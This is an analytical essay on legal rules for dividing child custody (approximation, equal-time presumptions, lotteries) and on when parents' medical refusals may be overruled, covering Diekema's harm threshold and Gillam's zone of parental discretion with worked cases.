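The law professor Elizabeth Scott proposed in 1992 that courts divide a child's time between divorced parents roughly as the parents had divided the child's care before the divorce. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, judges and academics, adopted a version of this approximation rule in 2000. West Virginia's legislature later replaced the primary caretaker presumption with it.

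Scott and Emery (2014), in *Gender Politics and Child Custody*, argue that the rule's main advantage is that it depends on facts a court can check. One parent may know that the other pays little attention to their daughter but can seldom prove it to a stranger, whereas it is easier to prove who collects her from school. If both parents work full time, teachers, doctors, colleagues and babysitters can say who turned up. The court would hear evidence about the quality of a parent's care only if the other parent claimed that he or she was unfit. Serious domestic violence would count as unfitness, but the court would not allow claims that one parent had turned the child against the other.

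For the five-year-old, a 70/30 split means 9.8 nights in every fourteen with A and 4.2 with B, which a judge would round to ten and four. B keeps a substantial role in the child's life instead of becoming a visitor. Research that Scott and Emery cite found that fathers did about a third of the child care, so the typical father would get about 122 days a year.

Approximation also reduces the harm from mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that A did only 60 percent of the care. A loses 1.4 nights a fortnight. Under the primary caretaker presumption, the same mistake might have no effect, or it might persuade the judge that neither parent had clearly done most of the care, and A would lose the presumption entirely.

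However, small differences can matter a great deal if other laws attach consequences to them. Scott and Emery mention a Virginia statute that reduced the child support a parent owed if the child spent 110 days a year with that parent. B's 30 percent comes to 109.5 days, half a day short of the threshold, so B has a good financial reason to argue about who took the girl swimming.

Opponents of the approximation rule say it takes a division of labor that suited one household and imposes it on two. One parent may have worked long hours so that the other could stay at home, and after the divorce both may need jobs. In 2007 Iowa's highest court spoke approvingly of approximation but criticized it for stopping judges from considering anything except past care.

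Scott and Emery reply that past care is the best evidence available of things a court can't measure directly, such as a parent's competence and the child's attachment. They also point to the California families who agreed to joint custody but whose children gradually came to live mostly with their mothers, perhaps because people are more comfortable with the roles they already had. This evidence supports approximation as a forecast for the average family, but it doesn't help a father who has cut his working hours and can prove it. A sensible version of the rule might let parents prove a large change that has already happened, though each exception gives them something else to litigate.

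### Presumptions of equal time

Fathers' groups in the United States have campaigned since the 1970s for a presumption that children should divide their time equally between their parents. The typical bill would let a parent defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard of proof. Kentucky adopted a milder version in 2018. Its judges presume that joint custody and equal time are best for the child unless a parent shows that they more likely than not aren't. A parent under a domestic violence order can't rely on the presumption. Arkansas followed in 2021, West Virginia in 2022, and Florida and Missouri in 2023.

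West Virginia has tried three firm rules in about forty years. A father who had provided 30 percent of the care would have received only visitation in 1981, would have had about four nights a fortnight under the approximation rule, and would now start with seven.

Equal time needs the least evidence, because nobody has to establish who cared for the child in the past. It also treats mothers and fathers alike on its face, and it spares B the humiliation of losing. But in the running case it takes 73 nights a year from the parent who has done most of the care and gives them to the other. That is a real disadvantage if continuity matters to a five-year-old, especially continuity with the people who look after her every day.

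The presumption also leaves judges to apply the best-interests standard in contested cases. If A wants to keep the girl for ten nights, A has to prove that an equal split isn't best for her. A will then bring evidence about bedtimes, temperament, schools and B's failings, and the judge will have to weigh it all. The presumption changes who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, which is a considerable change, but it doesn't specify how to weigh the evidence. Requiring clear and convincing proof would discourage more of these fights, but it would also keep more children in arrangements that don't suit them.

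#### What happens after such laws pass

We learn little about a legal presumption by comparing children who live in two homes with children who live in one, because parents who choose to share care are likely to get on better and live closer together than parents who don't. A better study would follow all the families in a place before and after its law changed, and compare them with similar families elsewhere.

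Scott and Emery report that the family-law scholar Margaret Brinig studied a weaker law, an Oregon statute encouraging joint custody, and found that it changed custody orders only modestly. Many couples opted out. Brinig concluded that the law worked as a "penalty default", a result that parents dislike enough to negotiate something else. The Wisconsin and Virginia divorce files also suggest a limited effect, since fathers in Wisconsin had no larger share of their children's time than fathers in Virginia, despite Wisconsin's presumption of joint custody.

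Brinig also found that mothers made more claims of domestic violence where the law endorsed substantial contact with both parents. One explanation is that mothers exaggerated, because proof of violence had become the surest way to defeat a father's claim. Scott and Emery think this sometimes happens, and most lawyers in an Oregon survey agreed that parents sometimes raised marginal claims. It is equally possible that the claims were true and that mothers had not needed to make them before. An abused mother who did most of the care can keep her child under a primary caretaker rule by proving who cooked and cleaned, whereas under a presumption of equal time she has to prove the abuse.

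Proving domestic violence can be very difficult. Often only the family witnesses it, and victims may have hidden it even from friends. Studies in Scott and Emery's survey found allegations of domestic violence in 70 to 80 percent of contested custody cases. The study they call the most careful found some outside support, such as police records or medical reports, for about half of the abuse claims against fathers, though the other half were not necessarily false.

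More than half of American states have a separate presumption against giving custody to a violent parent. Scott and Emery would require stronger proof before it applies, to deter weak claims and make judges take the others more seriously. This seems reasonable under approximation, because a mother who can't prove abuse would still get custody time in proportion to the care she gave in the past. Under an equal-time rule, the higher standard would send more children to violent parents for half of every week.

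We can't tell from this evidence how Kentucky's children have fared. The Oregon and Wisconsin laws only encouraged or presumed joint custody, and parents found it easy to avoid. A law that starts every contested case from an equal split of nights could have larger effects, good or bad.

#### Australia and England turn back

In 2006 Australia introduced a presumption of "equal shared parental responsibility". It covered major decisions about a child, such as choosing a school, and didn't apply where there were reasonable grounds to believe a parent had been violent or abusive. But a court that ordered equal responsibility also had to consider equal time, and many parents believed the law entitled them to half of the child's time.

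In May 2024, the Family Law Amendment Act 2023 repealed both the presumption and the duty to consider equal time. Australian judges now apply a shorter list of best-interests factors that begins with safety.

England and Wales are moving in the same direction. A bill would repeal the 2014 presumption of parental involvement, but courts must still apply it until the repeal becomes law. That presumption is weaker still, since it allows for indirect involvement and doesn't imply any particular division of time.

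Neither country presumed equal time, so these reversals don't show that Kentucky's law has failed. They do suggest that a presumption can influence people well beyond its wording. If parents misread a rule about decisions as a rule about time, they may also overlook exceptions for violence when they negotiate privately. A frightened mother who has heard that "the law says fifty-fifty" may settle without reaching the judge who would have told her about the exception.

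### Drawing lots

Several serious writers have considered deciding custody by lot. Elster (1987) recalls in *Taming Chance* that during a discussion of custody law at a research seminar in Oslo, his colleague Karl Moene suggested flipping a coin. The suggestion led Elster to study lotteries in general. He thought they were most attractive when people have no reason to prefer one option, or can't compare the reasons they have.

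Deciding custody by coin toss is cheap and quick, and it favors neither mothers nor fathers. It also gives parents nothing to gain by collecting evidence of each other's faults. If, as Elster believed, the best-interests standard often produces only a guess, and an expensive and painful one, a coin toss is better for the child.

In the 70/30 case, though, the judge has a reason to prefer one parent. A fair coin would ignore A's greater role in the girl's life and give her an even chance of losing her main carer. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit avoided this problem by proposing lots only for equally acceptable parents. A court could also weight the lottery. Elster mentions that Georgia gave away land by lot in 1832 and allowed orphans, veterans and some others two chances instead of one. On the same principle, A could have a 70 percent chance of custody and B 30 percent.

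On average, A would then get 9.8 nights in fourteen, the same as under approximation. But the girl would live entirely with one parent, and three times in ten it would be the one who had done less of the care. Most parents and children would probably prefer approximation wherever sharing is practical, because it gives each parent a guaranteed share. A lottery makes more sense if the parents have shared the care equally and are about to live a thousand miles apart.

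Most people still find the idea repellent. Mnookin suggested in 1975 that their reaction might reflect the value of a hearing in which parents can take part and society shows that it takes the child seriously. Elster thought people hate to admit that reason can't settle a question, and therefore prefer "the rituals of reason". Both could be right. A hearing may comfort the parents even if it doesn't improve the decision, but the child suffers if it prolongs their fight.

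### Why legislatures keep the open standard

In 1990, Crippen counted at least sixteen states where courts had shown some favor to the parent who did most of the care. Yet hardly any state turned this into a firm rule, and the best-interests standard survived decades of almost unanimous criticism from scholars. Scott and Emery attribute this mainly to politics. Firm rules attract organized opponents because everyone can see whom they will help. Equal time favors fathers, and the primary caretaker presumption favors mothers. A list of factors doesn't provoke the same opposition because neither side can tell in advance whether it will lose.

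In California, for example, fathers' groups lobbied for a 1980 law that some people read as a preference for joint custody. Women's groups then organized, and in 1988 the legislature made clear that the law contained no such preference. In 2005 a coalition of fathers' groups backed a bill for equal time, but women's organizations, domestic violence groups, family lawyers and judges opposed it, and it never got out of committee. Legislators facing such a fight can leave the standard vague and let the courts make the unpopular decisions.

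More surprisingly, mothers' groups did little to promote the primary caretaker presumption and didn't even oppose Minnesota's repeal of it in 1989. Scott and Emery suggest that a rule so obviously favorable to mothers is hard to win support for, and that domestic violence seemed more urgent. Mothers may also have been fairly content with the existing law. In a survey of Oregon's family lawyers, 70 percent agreed that judges were biased against fathers, and only 5 percent that judges were biased against mothers.

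Judges and lawyers have no such stake in the outcome, but they also defended the open standard. Scott and Emery attribute this to judges' and lawyers' faith in psychologists, which makes a firmer rule seem unnecessary. They recommend that family courts screen psychological evidence for scientific reliability, as American courts generally do with expert evidence in other trials. If judges could no longer rely on opinions that fail this test, they might see the standard's weakness more clearly.

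Scott and Emery hoped in 2014 that approximation could break the deadlock, because it gives fathers more time than traditional custody and still recognizes the work that mothers have done. Their account of the deadlock fits the previous thirty years well, but the states that changed course from 2018 onwards chose equal time instead, and West Virginia gave up approximation to do so. Equal time is easier to explain to voters than a formula based on past caregiving, and legislators can defend it as fair to both sexes even when, as in the 70/30 family, one parent gains much more than the other.

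## When may parents' medical decisions be overruled under a harm threshold?

When parents agree to refuse a treatment, a court can leave their decision in place, which it cannot do when parents are fighting over custody. The pediatrician and ethicist Douglas Diekema (2004) argued in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* that only a significant risk of serious harm to the child justifies overruling such a decision. Most later defenses of the threshold in medicine build on his article. He called his test "the harm principle", after the principle of John Stuart Mill's that he drew on. Other writers usually say "harm threshold" to distinguish Diekema's test from Mill's principle.

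### Why not use best interests?

Diekema's first complaint about the best-interests standard was that it gives doctors and judges too little guidance. Nearly everyone would overrule parents who refuse a safe, simple treatment that will save their child's life, but there is less agreement about parents who refuse surgery for a cleft lip and palate.

The cleft lip is an odd choice of example. Brummett (2019) points out in *Whose harm?* that a parent who wants what is best for the child would agree to the surgery. It is hard to say whether refusing the surgery is harmful enough to justify force, and that is a difficulty for the harm threshold.

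Other examples make a more convincing case that "best interests" is indeterminate. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that accepting blood may deprive their child of salvation, and a court applying the standard must still decide whose idea of the child's good should prevail. Doctors treating leukemia tend to focus on the chance of survival and underestimate the side effects, discomfort and disruption of treatment. Parents may weigh survival against these burdens differently without caring any less about their child. Mnookin had made much the same complaint about values in custody law.

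Diekema also objected that the standard ignores the family's other legitimate interests. Nobody requires parents to pay for college or choose the best elementary school. Taken literally, the standard condemns ordinary family life. Diekema admitted to driving his own children to Starbucks to get his morning coffee, which exposed them to a small risk for no benefit of their own. Parents with several children can't do the best for each of them, because time and money spent on one are not available for the others.

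Diekema thought that courts had stopped enforcing the best interests standard in practice. They usually overruled parents when a child's life was in danger and doctors could readily treat the illness, and otherwise left parents a great deal of discretion. *Is 'best interests' the right standard in cases like that of Charlie Gard?* (2019) agrees that American doctors and judges tend to follow a harm test, and contrasts them with their British counterparts. Diekema relied on legal commentary and selected rulings instead of a count of cases, so his account is an informed impression of the law. It doesn't show that the courts are right, but it suggests that a doctor who takes the standard's official wording literally will seek court orders that judges are unlikely to grant.

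### From Mill's principle to a medical threshold

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. This principle protects an adult who refuses a blood transfusion for himself, but not a mother who refuses one for her daughter, because she is risking somebody else's life. Diekema added two requirements from the philosopher Joel Feinberg: the intervention must be effective at preventing the harm, and there must be no equally effective measure that would compromise other values less.

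Almost everything parents do carries some risk, so Diekema needed a stricter threshold than harm of any kind. He used Feinberg's account of serious harm, which includes damage to physical health or normal bodily functioning, absorbing pain, grotesque disfigurement and the loss of emotional stability. The threatened harm doesn't have to be death, although Goldstein, Freud and Solnit's 1979 proposals required that when parents refused medical care. In one of Diekema's examples, a child with cancer is in intense pain, but his parents forbid painkillers because they fear the drugs will kill him. If gentler methods such as hypnosis don't work, the state may make sure he gets the drugs.

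A doctor applying the threshold compares the parents' choice with the other options. If their choice doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of serious harm, she should tolerate it, even if she would never have made it herself.

### The eight conditions

Diekema would let the state force treatment on a child only if all of these conditions hold:

1. By refusing, the parents place the child at significant risk of serious harm.
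2. The harm is imminent, so that someone must act now to prevent it. Otherwise doctors should keep trying to reach agreement with the parents.
3. The child needs the refused treatment in order to avoid the harm.
4. The treatment has proven efficacy. Experts should agree that it is likely to work, and the state should not impose experimental treatments.
5. The treatment offers a clear net benefit. It must not itself put the child at significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefits over burdens must be significantly better than that of the parents' choice. The damage that coercion does to the family also counts.
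6. No milder alternative would prevent the serious harm while intruding less on the parents' authority and being more acceptable to them.
7. The state would intervene in every similar case, whatever the parents' reasons.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

Even when all eight conditions hold, the state should do no more than it has to. The child will usually stay at home, and doctors may give only the treatment that prevents the harm.

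The requirement to ignore parents' reasons is controversial. According to Bioethics Today's *Parental Reasons, Ethical Responses*, Moore and Caruso Brown argue that a parent's reasons can make an otherwise unethical decision ethical, or the reverse. Their critics largely accept that reasons matter in practice. For example, a doctor may be able to use laboratory results to reassure a father who fears contaminated blood, but not to answer a religious objection. But if she can't persuade either parent, both children face the same danger, so Diekema would treat the two cases alike.

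The conditions apply only when parents refuse treatment. *Pediatric Bioethics*, a newsletter from the hospital Children's Mercy, offers separate guidance on cases where parents demand a treatment that doctors consider useless.

### A transfusion and a vaccination

Suppose a girl is bleeding heavily after a car accident and will probably die without a transfusion, but her parents refuse one because they are Jehovah's Witnesses. Another couple refuse the routine measles vaccine for their healthy toddler, in a town where nearly everyone else is vaccinated.

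| Condition | Transfusion | Measles vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risk of serious harm | Yes, she will probably die | No, he is unlikely to catch measles |
| Imminent harm | Yes | No |
| Treatment necessary | Yes | No, he will probably stay well without it |
| Proven efficacy | Yes | Yes |
| Clear net benefit | Yes, a great benefit at little medical risk | Small, because his risk is already low |
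| No milder alternative | Yes, unless bloodless treatment would work | No, doctors can wait and keep persuading |
| Same action in similar cases | Yes, including non-religious refusals | Possible, but it would mean forcing many families |
| Most parents would agree | Very probably | Uncertain |

The state may overrule the girl's parents because her life is in danger and transfusions are safe and effective. If she instead needed blood for an operation next month, the doctors would have time to consider bloodless techniques or talk to the elders of her parents' church. They should try these first, and if a bloodless operation would protect her just as well, the state has no reason to use force.

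The vaccination case fails the first condition because the toddler is at little risk in this town, even though the vaccine works and is very safe, and his doctor may firmly believe that it is best for him. Diekema thought that a parent might even appeal to the child's best interests in refusing, since other people's immunity protects him and he avoids a small chance of a bad reaction. That protection depends on how many other parents vaccinate. In an epidemic, the refusal could cross the threshold, although the state would still have to consider quarantine if the parents preferred it.

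A deep, dirty wound in a child without tetanus immunity could also justify vaccinating him by force, but only against tetanus. Doctors couldn't add a chickenpox vaccine during the same visit. All of this concerns vaccination for the child's own sake. The state can also require vaccines to protect other people, but the eight conditions don't determine when it should.

Brummett complicates the transfusion case by imagining a society in which 95 percent of people are Jehovah's Witnesses. Most parents there would believe that a transfusion exposes a child to the worst possible harm, so the same conditions would lead the state to stop parents who *wanted* one. Brummett supports saving the girl's life, but he argues that doctors must first assume that accepting blood won't cost her eternal salvation, and that they should admit and defend this assumption. Diekema's complaint that best interests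 doesn't settle whose values prevail therefore also applies to his own test, at least when the parents' beliefs are about the next life.

### When the treatment is itself dangerous

Colin Newmark was a young boy in Delaware with Burkitt's lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer. His parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused chemotherapy that offered him less than a 40 percent chance of survival. The state's child protection agency asked for authority to treat him, but the Delaware Supreme Court sided with his parents.

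Most of the conditions favoured treatment. Diekema calculated that refusing it raised Colin's risk of death from about 60 percent to 100 percent. Doctors had no other proven treatment, and waiting more than a few days would have made success less likely. The deciding condition was net benefit, because the court considered the chemotherapy so toxic, dangerous and likely to fail that it didn't justify overruling the parents. Diekema accepted that people could disagree with this calculation, but he thought the court was right to focus on harm to Colin and not on his parents' religion.

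*New ethical guidance on pediatric decision making* gives the contrasting example of a six-year-old with leukemia who has a 90 percent chance of surviving for five years with chemotherapy. Doctors would be justified in insisting on treatment. But no figure between 40 and 90 percent marks the point at which force becomes acceptable, and a judge has to weigh the suffering against the chance of survival. This kind of weighing makes the best interests standard so difficult to apply. Under a harm threshold, doctors and judges avoid it in most disagreements, because they have to do it only after finding a significant risk of serious harm, but they still face it in the hardest cases.

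### Ross's constrained parental autonomy

Before Diekema, the pediatrician and ethicist Lainie Friedman Ross proposed a different limit, which she called constrained parental autonomy. As Diekema summarizes it, parents may sacrifice some of one child's interests for the family's sake as long as they meet every child's basic needs. They may not abuse, neglect or exploit a child, and they must give each child the goods, skills, liberties and opportunities needed to become an autonomous adult who can form and follow a plan of life.

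The two tests will usually agree in an emergency. Ross would let the state overrule a refusal that threatens a child's life or creates a high risk of serious illness, if the treatment is proven effective and likely to succeed. The tests can differ when harm builds up slowly. If parents kept a healthy boy safe and well fed but never let him learn to read, it would be hard to name an imminent harm, but they would plainly be failing to provide a skill he will need as an adult.

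Ross also wants her model to guide parents' choices, according to *The Best Interest Standard Is the Best We Have*, a reply to her. The model's emphasis on autonomy fits some children poorly. A girl with a severe intellectual disability may never be able to plan her own life, whatever her parents do, so they need some other account of what they owe her.

### Does "best" have to mean the best?

In 1997, the philosopher Loretta Kopelman defended the best-interests standard by rejecting a literal reading of it. She distinguished between using it as an ideal, as a threshold for intervention, and as a standard of reasonableness. In a passage that Diekema quotes, she wrote that the standard requires adults to focus on the child and choose wisely among the alternatives, while recognizing that people's lives are "woven together". It doesn't require what is "literally best for a child, ignoring all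 other considerations", so a father who takes his children along to get coffee has done nothing wrong.

Johan Bester, a physician and ethicist, takes a similar view. In *The best interest standard and the ethical work it does* (2018), he complained that critics attack a version of the standard very different from the one its defenders hold, and that they often test it on intractable moral dilemmas, which are difficult for any principle to resolve.

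Diekema replied that a standard that lets parents choose less than the best is no longer really a best-interests standard. He also noted that when Kopelman and Kenneth DeVille discussed coercion, they required clear and convincing evidence of "likely and serious harm" to the child. Kopelman and Diekema therefore hold similar views on the use of force.

Their disagreement is partly about words, but the words can affect what doctors do. A doctor who believes she should report parents for acting against a child's best interests may report some who have only made a second-best choice. A reasonableness test could also allow more decisions to be overruled than Diekema's test would. Suppose a boy has itchy, sore eczema that a cheap, safe cream would clear, and his parents refuse it for no particular reason. Their decision is unreasonable, but it hardly puts him at significant risk of serious harm.

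### Does Mill's principle support the threshold?

Taylor (2023), in *The harm threshold and Mill's harm principle*, argues that Mill would not have tolerated such a decision either. Mill wrote that preventing harm to others is the *only* purpose that justifies force, which makes harm necessary for intervention, but he didn't say how serious the harm must be. Feinberg supports Diekema even less, because he called the prevention of harm to others "always a good reason" for a criminal law, which leaves room for other good reasons.

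On Taylor's reading, Mill held that any action that harms other people falls within society's jurisdiction, but that whether society is justified in using force depends on whether the harm comes from failing in a duty to somebody. Mill gave parents no exemption. He complained that people talk as if a man's children were "literally, rather than metaphorically, a part of himself", and he wanted the state to watch closely over any power it lets one person hold over another.

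In Taylor's view, parents have a duty to protect their child's health, which requires particular acts when the child is ill. The parents of the boy with eczema have failed in this duty, so the state would be justified in making them treat him, though it wouldn't have to. Mill accepted that prudence may count against enforcing a duty, and Taylor agrees that policing every lapse would be extremely inefficient for the state.

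She adds that a single counterexample would refute the claim that only serious harm justifies intervention, and suggests as examples laws against smacking a child even once and rules requiring vaccination. These examples are only limited evidence against Diekema's threshold, because his conditions cover forcing treatment on a child, not punishing assault, and he allows a separate public-health case for vaccination. American states also generally let parents use moderate physical punishment. Taylor counts education, counseling and support for families as state intervention too. Diekema wants doctors to work with parents who refuse treatment and reserves his threshold for coercion, so the two may not disagree about these milder measures.

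A defender of the threshold could also argue for it without relying on Mill. Diekema gives other reasons for deferring to parents: they usually know their child best, they have to balance the needs of everyone at home, and families need some freedom from intrusion. On these grounds, a tube of cream hardly justifies a court order and a frightened family. Taylor could agree that the state should not intervene over the eczema, while insisting that the parents would have no right to complain if it did.

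That is a real difference in principle, and I think Taylor is right that Mill doesn't supply the word "serious".

To apply her own test, however, a judge needs an account of what parents owe their children, and people who disagree about a good upbringing will also disagree about that.

### Can a harm test help anyone choose a treatment?

In *The Harm Principle Cannot Replace the Best Interest Standard*, Bester wants a framework that guides medical decisions as well as limiting them. His proposal draws on best interests and includes harm as one consideration. A harm threshold alone gives parents little guidance. If doctors can offer a girl three treatments and none puts her at serious risk, the threshold allows all three and gives her parents no reason to prefer one that works faster and has fewer side effects.

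Defenders mainly answer that the threshold is only a test for when to intervene. Brummett explains that Diekema still uses best interests to advise parents, and illustrates this with the tetanus case. A doctor believes that vaccination is best for a child both before and after he gets a dirty wound, and she tries to persuade his parents both times. She turns to the state only after the wound because the risk is then higher, even though her view of his best interests is the same.

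This answers the charge that the threshold expects too little of parents, but it doesn't fully settle which treatment to choose once a court has overruled them. Suppose one course of chemotherapy offers a 90 percent chance of survival and another offers 88 percent, and the parents will accept only the second. A doctor seeking the best medical result would choose the first. Under Diekema's conditions, she should accept the second unless two more deaths per hundred children count as a significant increase in risk.

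In June 2022, Diekema, Ross, Kopelman and Bester met with 13 other scholars at Saint Louis University. Salter, Hester and colleagues (2023) published the group's six recommendations in *Pediatric decision making*. As Rotermund reports in *SLU Ethicists, Leading Scholars Publish Guidance for Parents, Physicians Making Medical Decisions*, parents should promote their child's health while balancing other obligations, and doctors should concentrate on the child's health. Doctors should turn to the state only when less restrictive measures have failed and the parents' decision either creates a significant risk of serious, imminent harm or fails to meet the child's basic interests. The first ground resembles Diekema's test, and the second resembles Ross's.

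A teaching case in Salter (2026), *Between Patient, Parent and Provider*, shows why it helps to have both. Jaylen is nine and has had moderate-to-severe Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, for two years. Standard treatment hasn't controlled it, and his doctor recommends the drug infliximab. His parents worry about its long-term effects on his immune system and want to try an elimination diet, which no published evidence supports for Crohn's. The doctor fears that the disease will progress and stunt Jaylen's growth, but accepts that he is in no immediate danger.

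If imminence means that the harm itself must be close, Diekema's conditions rule out force for now. A doctor relying on the basic-interests ground could act sooner, once she had tried everything milder, because normal growth is plausibly a basic interest. But Diekema's discussion of Colin Newmark suggests a more flexible reading. Colin needed to start treatment urgently because a delay of more than a few days would have reduced his chances. On that reading, Jaylen's case becomes urgent when further delay would make him lose growth that he can't recover, which could be long before his life is at risk.

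## How does the zone of parental discretion work at the bedside?

Hospitals resolve many disagreements like the one over Jaylen's diet without going to court, so staff need a way to decide which parental choices to accept. In 2016 Lynn Gillam, an ethicist at the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne, proposed a series of questions for staff to work through. She called the range of acceptable choices the zone of parental discretion. A choice in the zone may not be the best for the child, but it isn't harmful enough to overrule.

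Gillam's questions put the harm threshold into practice. They also cover parents who ask for something doctors don't recommend, whereas Diekema's eight conditions cover only refusals. *When Doctors and Parents Disagree* (Gillam, McDougall and Delany, 2016) developed the idea using real hospital cases.

### From "what is best?" to "how bad is this?"

The hospital's Children's Bioethics Centre has advised staff on difficult cases since 2005. The University of Melbourne reports that about 22 percent (roughly 40) of the centre's 180 or more cases involved parents who disagreed with doctors' recommendations.

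In an interview for the Pediatric Ethics Podcast's *Zone of Parental Discretion* (2021), Gillam said that meetings about these cases usually began with the child's best interests and often went "round and round in circles". Sometimes nobody could predict the medical outcome, and sometimes the parents and doctors valued different things. The staff found it much easier to agree on whether the parents' choice would harm the child.

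A typical case involved a child with severe brain damage who depended on a ventilator and probably had no awareness. The doctors wanted to stop ventilation and the parents wanted to continue. It was hard to be sure that dying would be better for the child, but easier to agree that ventilation wasn't harming a sedated child who showed no sign of suffering. The parents' choice was therefore within the zone of parental discretion, even though the doctors feared it would lead to a worse death some months later.

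Gillam's zone has two boundaries, the best option for the child at the top and harm at the bottom. She thinks Australians already judge parents' choices of school, sport and family meals this way. Another of her cases falls between the boundaries. A child whose parents were Jehovah's Witnesses had a form of anemia that drugs could manage but transfusions would manage better. The drugs would make the child shorter as an adult, so the staff had to decide whether the lost height was a significant harm or just a worse result.

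### The five questions

Gillam's questions come in two stages. The first three are about the parents' decision, and the last two are about overruling it.

1. What do the parents want?
2. How would their decision affect the child?
3. Would the effects be bad enough to amount to probable significant harm?
4. How would it affect the child if staff overruled the parents, or tried to?
5. Would that harm the child more than the parents' decision would?

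Staff should overrule the parents only if the answer to the third question is yes and the answer to the fifth is no.

The first question can take time to answer because parents may have misunderstood the treatment or may still be undecided. For the second, staff consider many parts of the child's life, including pain, life expectancy, play, school, relationships and living at home. Stewart explains in *Navigating the Zone of Parental Discretion* that a significant harm is a big difference in the child's well-being between the two options.

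This comparison is useful when every option is dangerous. *As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)* describes a girl called Gracie who needed a ventilator to live but still had sudden, life-threatening drops in oxygen. A rule against every choice with a significant risk of serious harm would leave her parents no options. Staff can still ask whether one option is much worse for her than another.

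People who find a decision harmful tend to assume that they should prevent it, so they can easily stop after the third question. *Decision‐making at the borderline of viability* (Gillam, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017) discusses whether doctors may give intensive care to a baby born at 24 weeks if his parents refuse it. Gillam compared palliative care that the parents supported with intensive care that they opposed. Intensive care might mean months of painful procedures with angry or distressed parents at the bedside, and perhaps a series of foster placements afterwards. She asked whether doctors were "sure enough" that the parents' decision was "bad enough" to justify overruling it, and concluded that, without detailed information about the baby, they were not.

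Dominic Wilkinson, a neonatologist writing in the same article, preferred numerical boundaries. If the chance of death or profound disability is 50 percent or less, doctors should usually treat the baby. Between 50 and 90 percent, they should follow the parents' wishes, and above 90 percent they should usually not treat. He described two imaginary babies of the same gestational age, a larger girl with a 33 percent chance of a poor outcome and a smaller boy with a 71 percent chance. Doctors would treat the girl even if her parents objected, but would let the boy's parents decide.

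These boundaries make decisions more predictable, but they count profound disability as a poor outcome alongside death, which is a value judgment. They also leave out Gillam's last two questions.

The fourth question also covers unsuccessful attempts, since a legal fight can affect a child whoever wins. The Conversation's *When parents disagree with doctors on a child’s treatment* describes the case of Oshin Kiszko, a six-year-old with brain cancer whose parents wanted only palliative care. In March 2016 an Australian court ordered chemotherapy. After two more court cases, the latest judgment supported palliative care because his chance of a cure had fallen. A hospital considering court therefore has to ask how much the treatment could still help the child once the dispute is over.

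### A girl whose parents decline a feeding tube

Stewart, an ethicist at Covenant Health in Canada, discusses the case of Holly, an eleven-year-old with severe spastic cerebral palsy and developmental delays. Holly has trouble swallowing, so meals are slow and she coughs, chokes and brings food back up. Thickened food hasn't solved the problem. She is at the 10th percentile for length but far below the 3rd for weight, with almost no fat under her skin.

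Her doctors recommend a gastrostomy, a feeding tube through the wall of the abdomen. Her parents refuse because they fear she will become too heavy for them to handle and don't want to take away her pleasure in eating.

Staff should first check what the parents think they are refusing. Holt (2017), in *Exploring Information Sharing with Families Making Decisions about Gastrostomy Feeding*, notes that a tube can supplement meals as well as replace them. Holly's parents might accept one if she could still eat some food by mouth. The Canadian Paediatric Society observes that many parents feel that feeding their child is an expression of love, so a doctor who talks only about calories may miss why they object.

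If staff accept the refusal, Holly keeps eating meals by mouth and stays light enough to lift, which may help her parents go on caring for her at home. But she stays badly undernourished and keeps choking. Doctors can't assume that a feeding tube would solve these problems, since systematic reviews cited by Holt found its risks and benefits for children like her unclear. Even so, Holly is already in such poor condition that the refusal probably causes significant harm.

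Overruling Holly's parents would mean an operation, and then they would have to use a feeding tube they never wanted for years. If they wouldn't use it, Holly might have to live somewhere else. Losing her home could easily be worse for her than being thin, but it is less clearly worse than starving. Staff should therefore begin with offers that meet the parents' objections, such as a hoist for lifting her and tube feeds alongside small meals. If the parents refused all of these, there would be a strong case for going to court.

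Different facts about her weight, choking and distress would change the answer. In these variations, the doctors recommend the tube each time.

| Holly's condition | Does refusing the tube cause probable significant harm? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Thin but gaining weight, rarely chokes, enjoys meals | No | Accept the refusal |
| Losing weight despite richer food, rarely chokes, enjoys meals | Yes | Press for tube feeds alongside meals |
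| Steady weight, but often chokes and her oxygen level falls | Yes, because eating is itself dangerous | Press for the tube to replace most meals |
| Steady weight, rarely chokes, but distressed at most meals | Possibly, if the distress is severe and a tube would relieve it | Look for the cause, then reconsider |
| Dying of another illness, sometimes chokes, enjoys meals | Probably not, as a tube has little time to help | Accept careful feeding by mouth |

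In the second row, the parents can preserve the pleasure they want to protect. In the third, they mostly can't, so Holly loses more if they are overruled, although not intervening is also more dangerous. In the fourth, Holly no longer gets much pleasure from mealtimes, so one of her parents' two reasons no longer applies.

Staff can accept a refusal and still set conditions. *The evolution of nutrition management in children with severe neurological impairment* recommends that children who continue eating despite known risks have a plan with specific triggers for reviewing the decision. Holly's parents and doctors might agree to reconsider if she lost a certain amount of weight or developed a serious chest infection.

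Reviews also help with the problem of cumulative harm. In *What's in It for the Kid?*, Antolovich, Sutherland and colleagues (2026) draw on their work at Gillam's hospital to argue that a single second-best decision may do no measurable damage, but a series can add up to serious harm, and each one may shift what the family and staff regard as acceptable. Postponing Holly's tube, skipping a swallowing test and missing a few weight checks might each seem minor. Antolovich and colleagues suggest that staff keep asking what is in it for the child, using the child's name.

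### When parents ask doctors to act

Parents who request a treatment, rather than refuse one, are asking doctors to act. In one of Gillam's cases, parents wanted a surgeon to amputate a leg he might have been able to save, because they thought their child would do better with a prosthesis than with repeated reconstruction. Her group thought the decision was within the zone, but the surgeon believed it was wrong. Gillam treats his right to decide what he will and won't do as a separate consideration. She also thinks that when intensive care is truly scarce, distributing it fairly takes priority over both the parents' wishes and the child's best interests.

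*The evolution of nutrition management* concerns only feeding, but Pickering (2016), in *Where angels fear to tread or In the Zone*, raises the broader worry that parents have discretion only where professionals allow it, because doctors or ethics committees decide where the zone ends. Somebody has to set a limit, but this worry is a good reason to include people from outside the treating team in setting it.

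### Do the rival principles converge?

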